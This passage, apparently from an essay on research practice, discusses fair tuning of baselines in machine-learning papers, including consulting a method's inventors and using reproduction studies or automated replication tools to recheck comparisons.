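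Inviting a baseline's inventors to check its settings addresses the most basic imbalance, since they know the method best and want it to do well. Hayler and colleagues plan to work with the inventors of the methods they test. This approach can fail, as the unanswered questions about RelGNN show, and researchers can't delay a new paper indefinitely while they wait for a reply. At a conference with anonymous review, the inventors may also be asked to review the paper, and writing to them would reveal who wrote it. A workable rule would be to give them a few weeks, then report whether they replied and what they changed.

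Conferences can also encourage checks after publication. In 2026, NeurIPS invited papers that reproduce published claims, including work on AI tools that replicate papers automatically. If such tools become reliable, they could test a comparison directly by rerunning the baseline with the new method's tuning budget. This would still require the code, the search ranges and the number of trials, so the tools would be most useful for papers that disclosed their tuning.
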